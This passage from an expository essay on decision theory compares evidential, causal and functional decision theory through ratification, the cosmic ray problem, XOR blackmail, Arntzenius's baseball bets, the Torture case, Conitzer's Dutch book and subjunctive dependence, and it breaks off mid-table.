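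Eells also developed a version in which the agent learns about herself as she deliberates. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a cycle in which she calculates the evidential values, leans toward one act, and recalculates in light of that leaning. Whether the cycle ends in agreement with CDT depends on how her beliefs change during it. Khan reports that in a model by Skyrms, an evidential agent who starts undecided about Newcomb's problem ends up likely, but not certain, to one-box. Simon Huttegger gets her to two-box by adding a separate process that gradually removes the correlation between her act and the contents of the box. He acknowledges that this process may fail if the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does.

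Khan shows that Huttegger's method doesn't generally make evidential and causal decision theory agree, even when it removes the whole correlation. In her version of the Death story, survival is worth 10, fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo subtracts 1, and Death's forecast is 99 percent reliable. Some causal theorists recommend fleeing with probability 0.474. If the evidential agent revises her two conditional probabilities by equal amounts until they meet, she becomes certain to stay in Damascus. She could end with a 0.474 probability of fleeing only if her beliefs followed one particular path.

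### Ratification

Jeffrey proposed a different repair, on which an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. A ratifiable act is one she would still prefer if she had finally decided on it.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. With K again for the upstream facts, an act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

the sum, over all K, of P(K | A) × U(A, K) ≥ the sum, over all K, of P(K | A) × U(B, K)

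Both sides use the probabilities that the agent would have after deciding on A. In the smoking lesion, an agent who had decided to refrain would put her risk of cancer at 1 percent. Refraining would then be worth $990,000 and smoking $991,000, so she would want to change her mind. If she had decided to smoke, she would put the risk at 99 percent, and smoking would be worth $11,000 against $10,000 for refraining. Smoking is therefore the only ratifiable act, and the same arithmetic shows that taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem.

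The rule gives no guidance if several acts are ratifiable. Skyrms imagines a nice demon who predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and rewards her if he is right, with $1 for Act 1 and $2 for Act 2. She is sure that he is right and 90 percent sure that he predicted Act 1. Both acts are ratifiable. Plain EDT recommends Act 2, since it values the acts at $1 and $2. CDT values them at $0.90 and $0.20 and recommends Act 1. Skyrms uses the example to prove that no coherent, continuous process of deliberation will bring EDT and CDT into agreement from every starting point. (Anyone who cares about payoffs will notice that EDT gives the better advice here.)

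In other problems, no act is ratifiable. For example, a mean demon takes $50 from the agent if he correctly predicted that she would choose Act 1, and $100 if he correctly predicted Act 2. Whichever act she decides on, she will wish she had decided on the other. Tossing a coin might help, but Skyrms notes that randomizing could be expensive, or that the demon might be able to predict the toss.

A further difficulty arises if an agent can decide on one act and then perform another by mistake. Bas van Fraassen imagined an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against her clone. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. If the two are prone to the same slips, the agent's act can remain evidence about the clone's act even after she has decided. Jeffrey reported this case, and in 2004 he conceded that ratification does not always bring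 EDT into line with CDT.

It is also doubtful that an agent who relies on ratification is still following EDT. To apply Skyrms's definition, she has to separate what her acts influence from what they don't, then evaluate a change of mind while keeping the upstream probabilities fixed, which is a causal comparison. James Joyce argued in 2007 that even the motivation for ratification appeals to causal relations. Skyrms thinks that once an agent has made these distinctions, maximizing causal expected utility directly is simpler.

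### A population of evidential agents

Eells also complained that the smoking lesion is contrived, because it asks people to choose without knowing what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the problem is more unfair to EDT than philosophers generally suppose. If everyone in the population followed EDT and believed the statistics, nobody would smoke, with or without the lesion, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated and the statistics would be false. To keep the statistics true, we have to imagine that the agent lives among people who decide in some other way, and that she doesn't know this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, although their abstract lists it among the cases where FDT earns more than EDT.

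This is a large concession. If an evidential agent knows that other people smoke because of a craving, while she decides by calculating expected utilities, she has good reason not to apply their cancer rate to herself. But she can't ignore everyone who reasons differently from her. Almost none of the people who have fallen off cliffs were following EDT, yet she should still conclude from their injuries that cliffs are dangerous. The natural explanation for treating the two cases differently is that a fall injures people whatever made them fall, whereas smoking in this world injures no one. That explanation relies on causal knowledge, which EDT was supposed to make unnecessary.

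A world where nobody smokes poses another difficulty. If an evidential agent there believed that smoking was a sign of the lesion, she would refrain, and there would be no smokers whose health could prove her wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's next problem is about an agent whose beliefs about her own behavior similarly keep her from getting evidence against them.

### The cosmic ray problem

Eve, an agent who follows EDT, must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she will have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

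It seems obvious that she should take the $100. But suppose Eve is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she took the $100, the most likely explanation would be a cosmic ray, and she would expect to lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1. Her beliefs are accurate, since she almost always takes the $1, and on the rare occasions when she takes the $100, a ray has struck her and she has to pay for the check-up.

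How certain does she have to be? Let e be the probability of a ray and q her prior probability that she will intend to take the $100. She could end up taking it in two ways. She might intend to take it and escape the ray, with probability q × (1 − e), or she might intend to take the $1 and be unlucky, with probability (1 − q) × e. Therefore

P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − q) × e / [(1 − q) × e + q × (1 − e)]

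If q and e are both very small, this is approximately e / (e + q). Taking the $100 then has an evidential value of about $100 − $1,000 × e / (e + q). Taking the $1 is worth about $1, because it is what she expected to do and is hardly any evidence of a ray. She takes the $1 when

1,000 × e / (e + q) > 99

1,000 × e > 99 × e + 99 × q

q < 9.1 × e

So Eve takes the $1 if her probability of intending to take the $100 is less than about nine times the probability of a ray. If a ray strikes one agent in a million, the figures are:

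| Prior probability of intending the $100 | Probability of a ray if she takes it | Evidential value of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 50% | −$400 |
| 5 in a million | 17% | −$67 |
| 9 in a million | 10% | $0 |
| 10 in a million | 9% | $9 |
| 20 in a million | 5% | $52 |
| 1,000 in a million | 0.1% | $99 |

Above the threshold, Eve takes the $100 and has no reason to regret it. If she were nearly certain of taking the $100, taking the $1 would be the sign of a cosmic ray. Either prediction about her choice can therefore be self-fulfilling, but predicting that she will take the $1 leaves her $99 poorer.

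Causal and functional agents do not have this problem, because neither thinks that taking the $100 would make a cosmic ray strike more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if someone warned these agents that they take the $100 only when a ray has struck, they would take it anyway and prove the warning false.

The tickle defense does not help Eve. It depends on whatever is correlated with her act working through her beliefs and desires, but a cosmic ray bypasses them. Knowing herself better could make her problem worse, since the more certain she is that she intends to take the $1, the stronger the evidence of a ray would be if she took the $100.

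Ratification does lead her to take the $100, because only that choice is ratifiable. If she had decided on the $1, she would think a ray very unlikely and see that switching to the $100 would gain her $99. If she had decided on the $100 and thought there was a 50 percent chance of a ray, she would still prefer it, because its expected value would be −$400, compared with −$499 for switching to the $1. But she reaches this answer by making the causal comparison that EDT was meant to avoid.

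An evidentialist might instead say that Eve should compare her possible decisions, because she controls what she decides but not whether a ray diverts her hand afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Brian Hedden's view that an agent should compare decisions rather than the acts they are meant to produce. If the ray strikes after the decision, deciding to take the $100 is no evidence of a ray and is worth about $100, so Eve decides to take it. This seems to be a good answer to that version of the problem. It fails if the ray strikes earlier and alters the decision itself, because deciding to take the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had struck.

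### Is Eve's prior unreasonable?

Yudkowsky and Soares connect the cosmic ray problem with Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 observation that sufficiently extreme priors about her own acts can lead an evidential agent to do anything, whatever she knows about the world. If she is certain that she will take the $1, she never considers the $100. The cosmic ray case shows that a little doubt is not enough, because it may only let her imagine the better act as a symptom of something terrible.

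Yudkowsky and Soares see the tickle defense and ratification as exploiting the same weakness, since both push an agent's probability of one-boxing down to zero so that she two-boxes. A result from Skyrms supports this reading. If an agent knows that she will maximize causal expected utility, and knows how she would break any tie, she must be certain in advance that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, she must then be certain that she will take both boxes. The evidential value of one-boxing is therefore undefined, and EDT no longer conflicts with CDT.

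In Eve's defense, very few people would have a prior like hers. If a ray strikes one agent in a million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of intending to take the $100 is about 110 times higher than she needs to justify taking it. The rarer the ray, the more extreme her prior has to be for her to refuse the $100. Eve could also avoid the problem by occasionally taking the option she doesn't favor. If she did this once in a thousand choices, for reasons unconnected with cosmic rays, taking the $100 would no longer be a sign of a ray.

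If she does have the prior, it is harder to say what is wrong with it. It is accurate, since she does take the $1. An evidentialist also can't tell her that she should expect to take the $100 because it is the better choice, since according to EDT, which choice is better depends on what she expects to do. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce's complaint that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it gives good advice only after someone else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

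Isaac Levi would reject the setup, because he held that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her own acts: "deliberation crowds out prediction". But this defense would undermine EDT, which can't condition on an act that has no probability, while CDT can do without such probabilities. Joyce disagrees with Levi, and thinks that an agent who regards herself as free may have beliefs about her own acts that go against her past record. This would allow Eve, but not require her, to stop expecting herself to take the $1, however often she has done so before.

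The problem therefore counts against EDT mainly as a theory of what is rational. It gives little reason to expect ordinary evidential agents to turn down $100. A practical objection would require a case where an evidential agent loses money despite having unremarkable priors and knowing her own mind. Yudkowsky and Soares say the blackmail problem they discuss next is such a case.

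## Cases where evidential agents pay for good news

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. The agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent's behavior finds out whether the scandal is real, and may then send the agent a message asking for $100 million. Paying has no effect on the scandal. But the researcher's rule for sending the message leads an evidential agent that receives it to pay, even if the agent's beliefs are accurate and it knows exactly how it makes decisions.

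Later papers by Soares replaced the stock market in the problem with a house and called it XOR blackmail. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

### A letter about termites

A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true. The predictor also forecasts whether the owner would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter, which explains the whole procedure and asks for the money. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

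1. The house has no termites, and the owner will pay.
2. The house has termites, and the owner will not pay.

If the forecasts are never wrong, there are four possible cases:

| | Owner who would pay | Owner who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter; loses $1,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An owner who would pay gets the letter only when her house has no termites, and an owner who would refuse gets it only when her house has them. Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, the predictor makes no threat.

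Suppose the letter arrives. An evidential owner pays, reasoning that if she pays, she has no termites and will lose only $1,000, but if she refuses, she has termites and will lose $1,000,000. A causal owner refuses, because that saves her $1,000 whether or not there are termites. A functional owner also refuses, because she thinks a different decision would have changed the forecast, and so perhaps whether she got the letter, but not whether she has termites.

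Let t be the probability of termites. Before anyone knows whether a letter will come, the average results are

Owner who would pay: −$1,000,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t)

Owner who would refuse: −$1,000,000 × t

Payers are worse off by $1,000 times the probability that there are no termites. If that probability is 99 percent, they lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. In the stock market version, an agent that would pay loses an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

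(Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, print a formula that charges payers the $1,000 even when no letter comes. With a 1 percent chance of termites, it gives an average loss of $11,000 instead of $10,990. Refusing is still better.)

The tickle defense doesn't help the owner, because self-knowledge does not remove the correlation. Her decision and the termites start out independent, like two coins thrown in different rooms. The letter makes each evidence about the other, just as an honest report that exactly one coin landed heads would make each coin evidence about the other, however well we understood how they were thrown.

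Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratification doesn't help either, because they think the owner will pay even if she knows she is going to. That depends on how ratification is defined. By Skyrms's definition, only refusing is ratifiable, because an owner who had decided to pay would be sure her house was sound and would rather keep the $1,000. But this definition compares paying and refusing by their causal effects. If she instead conditions on deciding to pay and then refusing, the letter implies that she has termites, so paying still looks better.

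An evidential owner pays even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose that 1 percent of houses have termites and the forecasts are right 99 percent of the time. After the letter arrives, the probability of termites is about 0.01 percent if the owner pays and 50 percent if she refuses. If the forecasts are right only 55 percent of the time, the probabilities are 0.8 and 1.2 percent. That difference is worth about $4,000 to her, so she still pays.

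Levinstein and Soares admit that some readers may be tempted to pay. Suppose the predictor is again perfect, and that 1,000 owners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, with 10 infested houses in each group. Of the payers, 990 get letters and lose $1,000 each. Of the refusers, only 10 get letters, and they lose $1,000,000 each. Paying therefore looks like an excellent idea if we compare only the owners who get letters, but that comparison leaves out the 990 refusers who got no letter and lost nothing, and the 10 payers who had termites and got no letter.

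### The baseball bets

A similar question about whom to count came up earlier in a dispute over Newcomb's problem. Evidentialists often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, replies with a case in which causal agents get rich.

Mary is going to bet on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She believes, correctly, that the Yankees win 90 percent of them. For each game, she has to choose between two bets. If she backs the Yankees, she wins $1 or loses $2. If she backs the Red Sox, she wins $2 or loses $1. The expected values are

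Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70

So far, she should back the Yankees under both EDT and CDT. But just before she chooses, someone who perfectly predicts both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, the Yankees bet is worth $1 to an evidential agent and the Red Sox bet is worth $2. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees bet is worth −$2 and the Red Sox bet −$1. The Red Sox bet is worth more in both cases, so an evidential agent backs the Red Sox whatever she hears.

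| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | Wins $1 (90% of games) | Loses $2 (10% of games) | $0.70 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | Wins $2 (10% of games) | Loses $1 (90% of games) | −$0.70 |

In each of the two middle columns, backing the Red Sox is better by $1. But people who back the Red Sox hear bad news much more often, so they lose money overall. Mary would do better by ignoring the announcements.

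According to Arntzenius, a causal agent does ignore them. Which team wins doesn't depend on the bet, so he keeps his probability of a Yankees win at 0.9 and makes 70 cents a game. This works only because Arntzenius assumes, in a footnote, that the agent has no opinion about which bet he will make. If he were sure he would back the Yankees and then heard he would lose, he would conclude that the Yankees were going to lose and would want to switch. But once he was sure he would switch, he would expect the Yankees to win and would want to switch back. He would be like Gallow's traveler, who prefers whichever city he isn't going to.

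*Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price 2011) makes two objections. The first, which draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of backward causation, is that the example is subtly incoherent. Dummett thought that someone who believes she can bring about a past event can't also believe she can find out, independently of what she intends, whether it has happened. Mary's situation has a similar tension. Once she hears that she will win, she has to believe both that whichever team she backs is certain to win and that the Yankees win nine games in ten whichever team she backs.

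Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. *Why ain'cha rich?*, an essay on a later book by Ahmed, reports that he develops this point by counting an option as foreseeably worse only if it is worse on the agent's own evidence when she chooses. If Mary has just heard that she will win, she can foresee $2 from betting on the Red Sox and only $1 from betting on the Yankees. The relevant comparison is therefore with other people who have heard the same announcement, and among them the Red Sox backers do better.

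The essay replies that this way of choosing the statistics already assumes EDT. Evidential agents unsurprisingly do well if we score them by expected payoff conditional on the act and everything they know. The essay favors holding fixed the facts outside the agent's control, but concedes that it can't justify this without begging the question either.

By Ahmed's standard, people who receive the termite letter should also pay, since everyone who holds a letter has the same evidence and the payers among them lose less. In Newcomb's problem, all the agents have the same information when they choose, so it doesn't matter whether we average over everyone or only over people with that information. It matters here because an agent's disposition affects what she is likely to hear. Someone who wants to be richer on average over all the games, or all the houses, has a clear reason to prefer the causal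 agent's choices in both cases. That reason wouldn't persuade someone who cares only about how things look after the announcement.

Isaacs and Levinstein, who want to refute EDT, are not satisfied with the baseball case either. They find it odd that the case includes a predictor who foresees whether bets will win, and that the argument works only in the long run. They also reject Wells's 2019 case, in which an evidential agent is certain to end up poorer than a causal one. The two agents have different beliefs about what they will do, so Isaacs and Levinstein think the agents don't face the same decision.

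### Paying not to know

Before the announcement, Mary plans to back the Yankees and expects to make 70 cents. If she knows how she will react to the announcement, she expects to lose 70 cents by betting after she hears it. She would therefore pay up to $1.40 a game to stop the predictor from making the announcement, even though it would be true.

Arntzenius thinks something has gone wrong when an agent can foresee such a change of mind. He proposes Weak Desire Reflection: if all that will happen to you is that you learn more, your present estimate of an act's desirability should equal your expectation of your future estimate. If a friend with the same goals and initial beliefs as you had learned something relevant that she wasn't allowed to reveal, but she could still advise you, surely you should take her advice. Your better-informed future self is like this friend.

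Arntzenius uses a small version of Newcomb's problem to show that EDT violates the principle. Box B contains $1, and box A contains $10 if a 90 percent reliable predictor expected Mary to take only box A. His labels are the reverse of the usual ones. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes, and an hour later the game master carries out her instruction. By the time she looks, she is no longer quite sure what she typed.

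| | Take only box A | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before she looks | $9 | $2 |
| If she sees nothing in box A | $0 | $1 |
| If she sees $10 in box A | $10 | $11 |

The evidential agent prefers one box before looking, but knows that she will wish she had chosen both whatever she sees. Her current probability that the box is full equals the probability she expects to have after looking. But EDT uses probabilities conditional on her act, and these do not equal their expected later values. CDT uses only unconditional probabilities for what is in the box, so a causal agent prefers both boxes by $1 at every stage.

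*Can you control the past?* describes a friend who can see into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Everyone can work out in advance that the friend would always recommend taking both boxes. The essay finds this argument compelling but still favors one-boxing. An evidentialist can reasonably ask why the friend's advice should settle the matter, since people who follow such advice mostly find the opaque box empty.

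Isaacs and Levinstein discuss Optional Newcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent can pay to stay ignorant. The boxes are the usual ones. The experimenters will first show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She then takes one box or both. The predictor is good at foreseeing both decisions, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone.

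An evidential agent who sees inside the box will take both boxes, whether it is full or empty. She knows this at the first stage, so she expects to find the box empty if she doesn't pay. If she pays, she will choose without looking and take one box. With the usual 99 percent reliable predictor, she expects $989,999 if she pays and $11,000 if she doesn't. She therefore pays, and would pay any price up to $979,000.

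Although this purchase looks very strange, Isaacs and Levinstein don't regard it as EDT's worst failure. At the first stage, the agent would like to commit herself to taking one box whatever she sees. She can't, so she pays to prevent her later self from making what she now considers a mistake. People take similar precautions when they expect their future selves to act badly. The purchase also does well in terms of payoffs, since agents who make it usually leave with nearly a million dollars. A functional agent could save even the $1, because seeing a full box would not make her take both.

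### Lewis's ostrich

Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind when he accused EDT of managing the news and said that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think that he was right about EDT but chose a poor example. One-boxing doesn't by itself show that an agent is managing the news. Functional agents also take one box, but not because it is good news. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommends one-boxing too, because it tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life.

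Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, answers the charge that EDT is "ostrich-like" by pointing out that the term can mean several things. In some senses it applies to every standard decision theory, and in others it doesn't apply even to EDT. He prefers to reserve it for a theory that would tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because an evidential agent considers how likely disaster is if she takes it, not how likely she would then believe disaster to be, and taking the pill is no evidence that disaster won't happen.

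Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the definition. They think EDT mismanages the news in a less direct way, which their Torture case is meant to show.

John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will release him unharmed. If it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell with a light:

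- In the first round, the light flashes red with probability 90 percent after tails and 10 percent after heads. Otherwise it flashes green. The second round works in the same way unless John has interfered.
- If he sees green, he has nothing to decide. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red.
- After the first round, his captors erase his memory of it.

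John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. He cares a little about the dollar but much more about the torture.

If John doesn't pay, he never pays, so the light he sees is a genuine signal and his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays and the sequence is red then red, the second flash is no evidence because he rigged it, and the first makes the probability 0.9. If he pays and the sequence is green then red, both flashes are genuine and cancel out, so the probability is 0.5. Unless John is sure that this is the first round, his overall probability of torture given that he pays is between 0.5 and 0.9. That is lower than if he doesn't pay, so EDT recommends paying.

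It may help to imagine 200 prisoners in John's position, with 100 heads and 100 tails, and to count the red flashes:

| | Red flashes if no one pays | Red flashes if everyone pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prisoners whose coin landed heads | 20 | 29 |
| 100 prisoners whose coin landed tails | 180 | 189 |
| Share of red flashes that precede torture | 90% | 86.7% |

Paying produces 18 extra red flashes, divided equally between the two groups, which makes a red flash slightly less alarming. The captors torture 100 men whether or not the men pay, and the payers lose $218 in total. If John puts his probability of torture at 0.867, he thinks paying reduces it by 3.3 percentage points. Even if he has to pay in both rounds, paying is worth it to him as long as he would give more than about $61 to avoid torture.

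Causal and functional agents keep their dollar, since neither the act nor the decision procedure influences the coin. The tickle defense again doesn't help, because John's actual choice is what matters, not the beliefs and desires that lead him to it. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that a ratifiability requirement would probably change the verdict, but they are skeptical of such requirements. The case doesn't require unusual powers of prediction, since John only has to know that he would behave the same way in the same situation. A version with twins who are sure they will choose alike addresses readers who think that losing one's memory is itself a failure of rationality.

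In Torture, John also can't be excused as protecting himself from his own future mistakes, as the agent in Optional Newcomb could, because no later decision that matters depends on what he learns. People who pay end up poorer and face torture just as often, so the usual evidentialist argument that EDT agents end up richer counts against EDT here.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone who gets migraines. A company predicts her attacks and warns her the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send her false warnings at random, so that each warning is less bad news. Under EDT, she should not pay the fee, since she would have just as many migraines. But if she receives a warning and can't remember whether she has paid, learning that she had would be good news. Paying the dollar gives John similar good news, because it is evidence that he also paid in an earlier round, and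 therefore that the light he is looking at may be rigged.

By Ahmed's definition, John is still not an ostrich, because he has not tampered with his beliefs and he draws the correct conclusion from his evidence. But John pays to make a warning less informative, and a definition that excludes him leaves out much of what people find foolish about the ostrich.

### Does the argument depend on how John counts?

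The calculation assumes that seeing a red light now is stronger evidence of tails than learning that a red light flashes at some point. Some philosophers deny this because they accept what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis. According to the thesis, learning about one's own place in the world, such as what time it is now, should not change one's beliefs about what the world is like. When John sees red, all he learns about the world is that he sees red at least once, which rules out only the sequence of two green flashes.

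Isaacs and Levinstein work through the consequences and find that they destroy their own argument. The probability of at least one red flash is

1 − (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.59

whether John pays or not, because rigging the device can't affect a sequence in which he never sees red. The probability that the coin landed tails and he sees red at least once is 0.495 in both cases too. His probability of torture is therefore 0.495 / 0.59, or about 0.84, whatever he does, and an evidential John who accepts the thesis keeps his dollar. Among the 200 prisoners, this amounts to counting men instead of flashes. There are 118 who see red at least once, and 99 of them face torture, whether they pay or not.

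They have two replies. The first is that most philosophers reject the thesis, which has peculiar consequences. Suppose the captors replaced each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John would be certain to see both colors, so according to the thesis the flashes would tell him nothing about the coin.

The second reply is a new version of the case that uses a trick from Titelbaum. The captors toss another fair coin to decide whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John now never has the same experience twice, so the thesis no longer makes a difference. If he sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't, the same as when we counted flashes. Isaacs and Levinstein say that these figures are correct on all the major views about this kind of uncertainty.

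The new version also assumes that John thinks his choices under the dim and bright lights are related. Paying under a dim light lowers his probability of torture only because it indicates that he also pays under a bright one. The assumption is natural, since the brightness of the light is no reason to decide differently. An earlier argument against EDT, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, depends on the same assumption.

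### A guaranteed loss

Conitzer's argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The argument grew out of the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, since she knew all along that she would wake up. "Thirders" answer 1/3, since only a third of the awakenings in repeated trials would follow heads.

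Christopher Hitchcock designed a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 if the coin landed tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 if it landed heads. Each bet looks fair to a halfer, but if she takes them all, she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands.

An evidential halfer avoids the Dutch book. When she wakes, she assumes that if she accepts the bet now, she also accepts it at any other awakening. She would then lose 20 on tails and win only 10 on heads, so she declines. Rachael Briggs later proved that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both immune to Dutch books in problems of this type. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses the evidential halfer's immunity to defend the halfer answer, and maintains that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

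But Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this assumption. In his version, Beauty always wakes twice and can observe only the color of her room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either gray or the opposite of Monday's color. If she wakes in a white room, three of the four combinations of coin flips remain possible, and she should give each a probability of 1/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this, because each of the three includes exactly one awakening in a white room.

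Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her bet 1, which costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on "gray". In every white or black room, he offers her bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

| | Tuesday's room is gray | Tuesday's room is the opposite color |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 |
| Bet 2, first time | −24 | +9 |
| Bet 2, second time | Not on offer | +9 |
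| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts bet 1, since it has an expected profit of 1. In a white room, the probability of "opposite" is 2/3. A causal agent values the payout of bet 2 at (2/3) × 33 = 22, which is less than it costs, and turns it down. An evidential agent thinks that if she accepts in a white room, she accepts in a black one as well. If the second coin landed on "opposite", she therefore gains 18. Her expected profit is

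(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in a black room too. She loses 2 for certain.

Someone who accepts bet 2 every time should expect to lose 3 overall, so the mistake must be in the evidential agent's calculation. According to Conitzer, she is working from a biased sample. In a white room, she counts the profit her policy would earn in a black room. But accepting in a black room would lose her money only if the room were black on Monday and gray on Tuesday, and she can rule that out because she is in a white room.

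Conitzer finds it unreasonable for Beauty to escape the argument by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence of what she would do in a black one. If we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well. We could also add to the story that a brain scan has shown Beauty that the color of a room does not influence her decisions. The argument still works if she is only 99 percent confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

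The bookmaker doesn't rely on secret knowledge either. He needs to know only the color of the room, so he could sleep and wake alongside Beauty and lose his memory with her. She would accept the bets even if she knew his whole strategy from the start.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends evidential agents who reason in these ways about when and where they are. The essay traces Dutch book objections to "pragmatism", roughly the idea that we should judge a way of reasoning by how well it pays. An evidentialist who rejects this standard can accept the loss, but then she can't appeal to the money one-boxers make.

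Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss. Two women who think alike share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. If both follow EDT, they accept the same bets as Beauty and lose the same amount. He is more cautious about calling them irrational, since game theorists know many situations in which rational people do badly as a group. Unlike most people in those situations, though, these two want exactly the same thing.

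Conitzer admits that the argument does not apply to cases where an act is evidence about something in the environment, such as a lesion or a predictor's forecast. An evidentialist might stop treating her act as evidence about her own other choices and keep the rest of the theory, but he doubts that this can be done coherently.

The link between Beauty's choices in the two rooms would also be a strange part of the theory to give up. Both choices come from the same decision procedure, so FDT keeps the link too. A functional agent who first conditioned on the white walls, and then supposed that her procedure returned "accept" in both rooms, would calculate the same profit of 4 and lose the same 2. To avoid the loss, she would have to evaluate her policy with the probabilities she had before she saw the color of the room.

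## Dependence through a shared decision procedure

FDT uses the correlation between an act and a prediction of it but ignores the one between smoking and the lesion, although the agent's choice causes neither the prediction nor the lesion. To justify treating the two correlations differently, Yudkowsky and Soares need a kind of dependence that holds for predictions but not for lesions. They introduce it with an example about calculators.

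### Calculators that agree

Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too, although neither affects the other and their circuits may be quite different. They agree because they compute the same function on the same input. If the function's output were different, both displays would be different too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

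Suppose a scribe in Paris watches one of the calculators and writes down what it displays. Her note depends on the calculator causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. Causal dependence is therefore one kind of subjunctive dependence. The other kind is logical dependence, which links the two calculators even though neither influences the other.

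Suppose also that the calculator in Paris is pink and that, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colors match, but neither depends on the other in any sense.

Two calculators can produce matching sums without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, but a human calculator and an alien one on different sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently, would agree just as reliably. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist as objects in their own right.

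Logical dependence can be imperfect. A cosmic ray might strike one of the calculators, so its display is very good but not conclusive evidence of what the other shows. Similarly, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time still depends on the agent's decision procedure, though less closely than a perfect one. The predictor also doesn't have to contain a copy of the agent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who looks the agent up in an appointment book. If the book reliably shows where she will be, its entry for her depends on what her decision procedure returns.

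### Intervening on the procedure

A causal agent evaluates an act by setting the act by hand in a causal graph. A functional agent sets the output of her decision procedure instead. If F is the procedure and x is what she has observed, FDT is the rule to choose the act a that maximizes

the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

Levinstein and Soares summarize this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The agent's graph therefore needs variables for the values of mathematical functions, such as 6288 + 1048, alongside the usual variables for physical events. One of these variables stands for the output of the calculation she is carrying out. This need not be circular, since she can include the variable without knowing its value, and the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to construct a program that contains an accurate description of itself. The formula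 also depends on the logical arrows being drawn correctly, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for doing so.

With the arrows in place, the two problems look like this:

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
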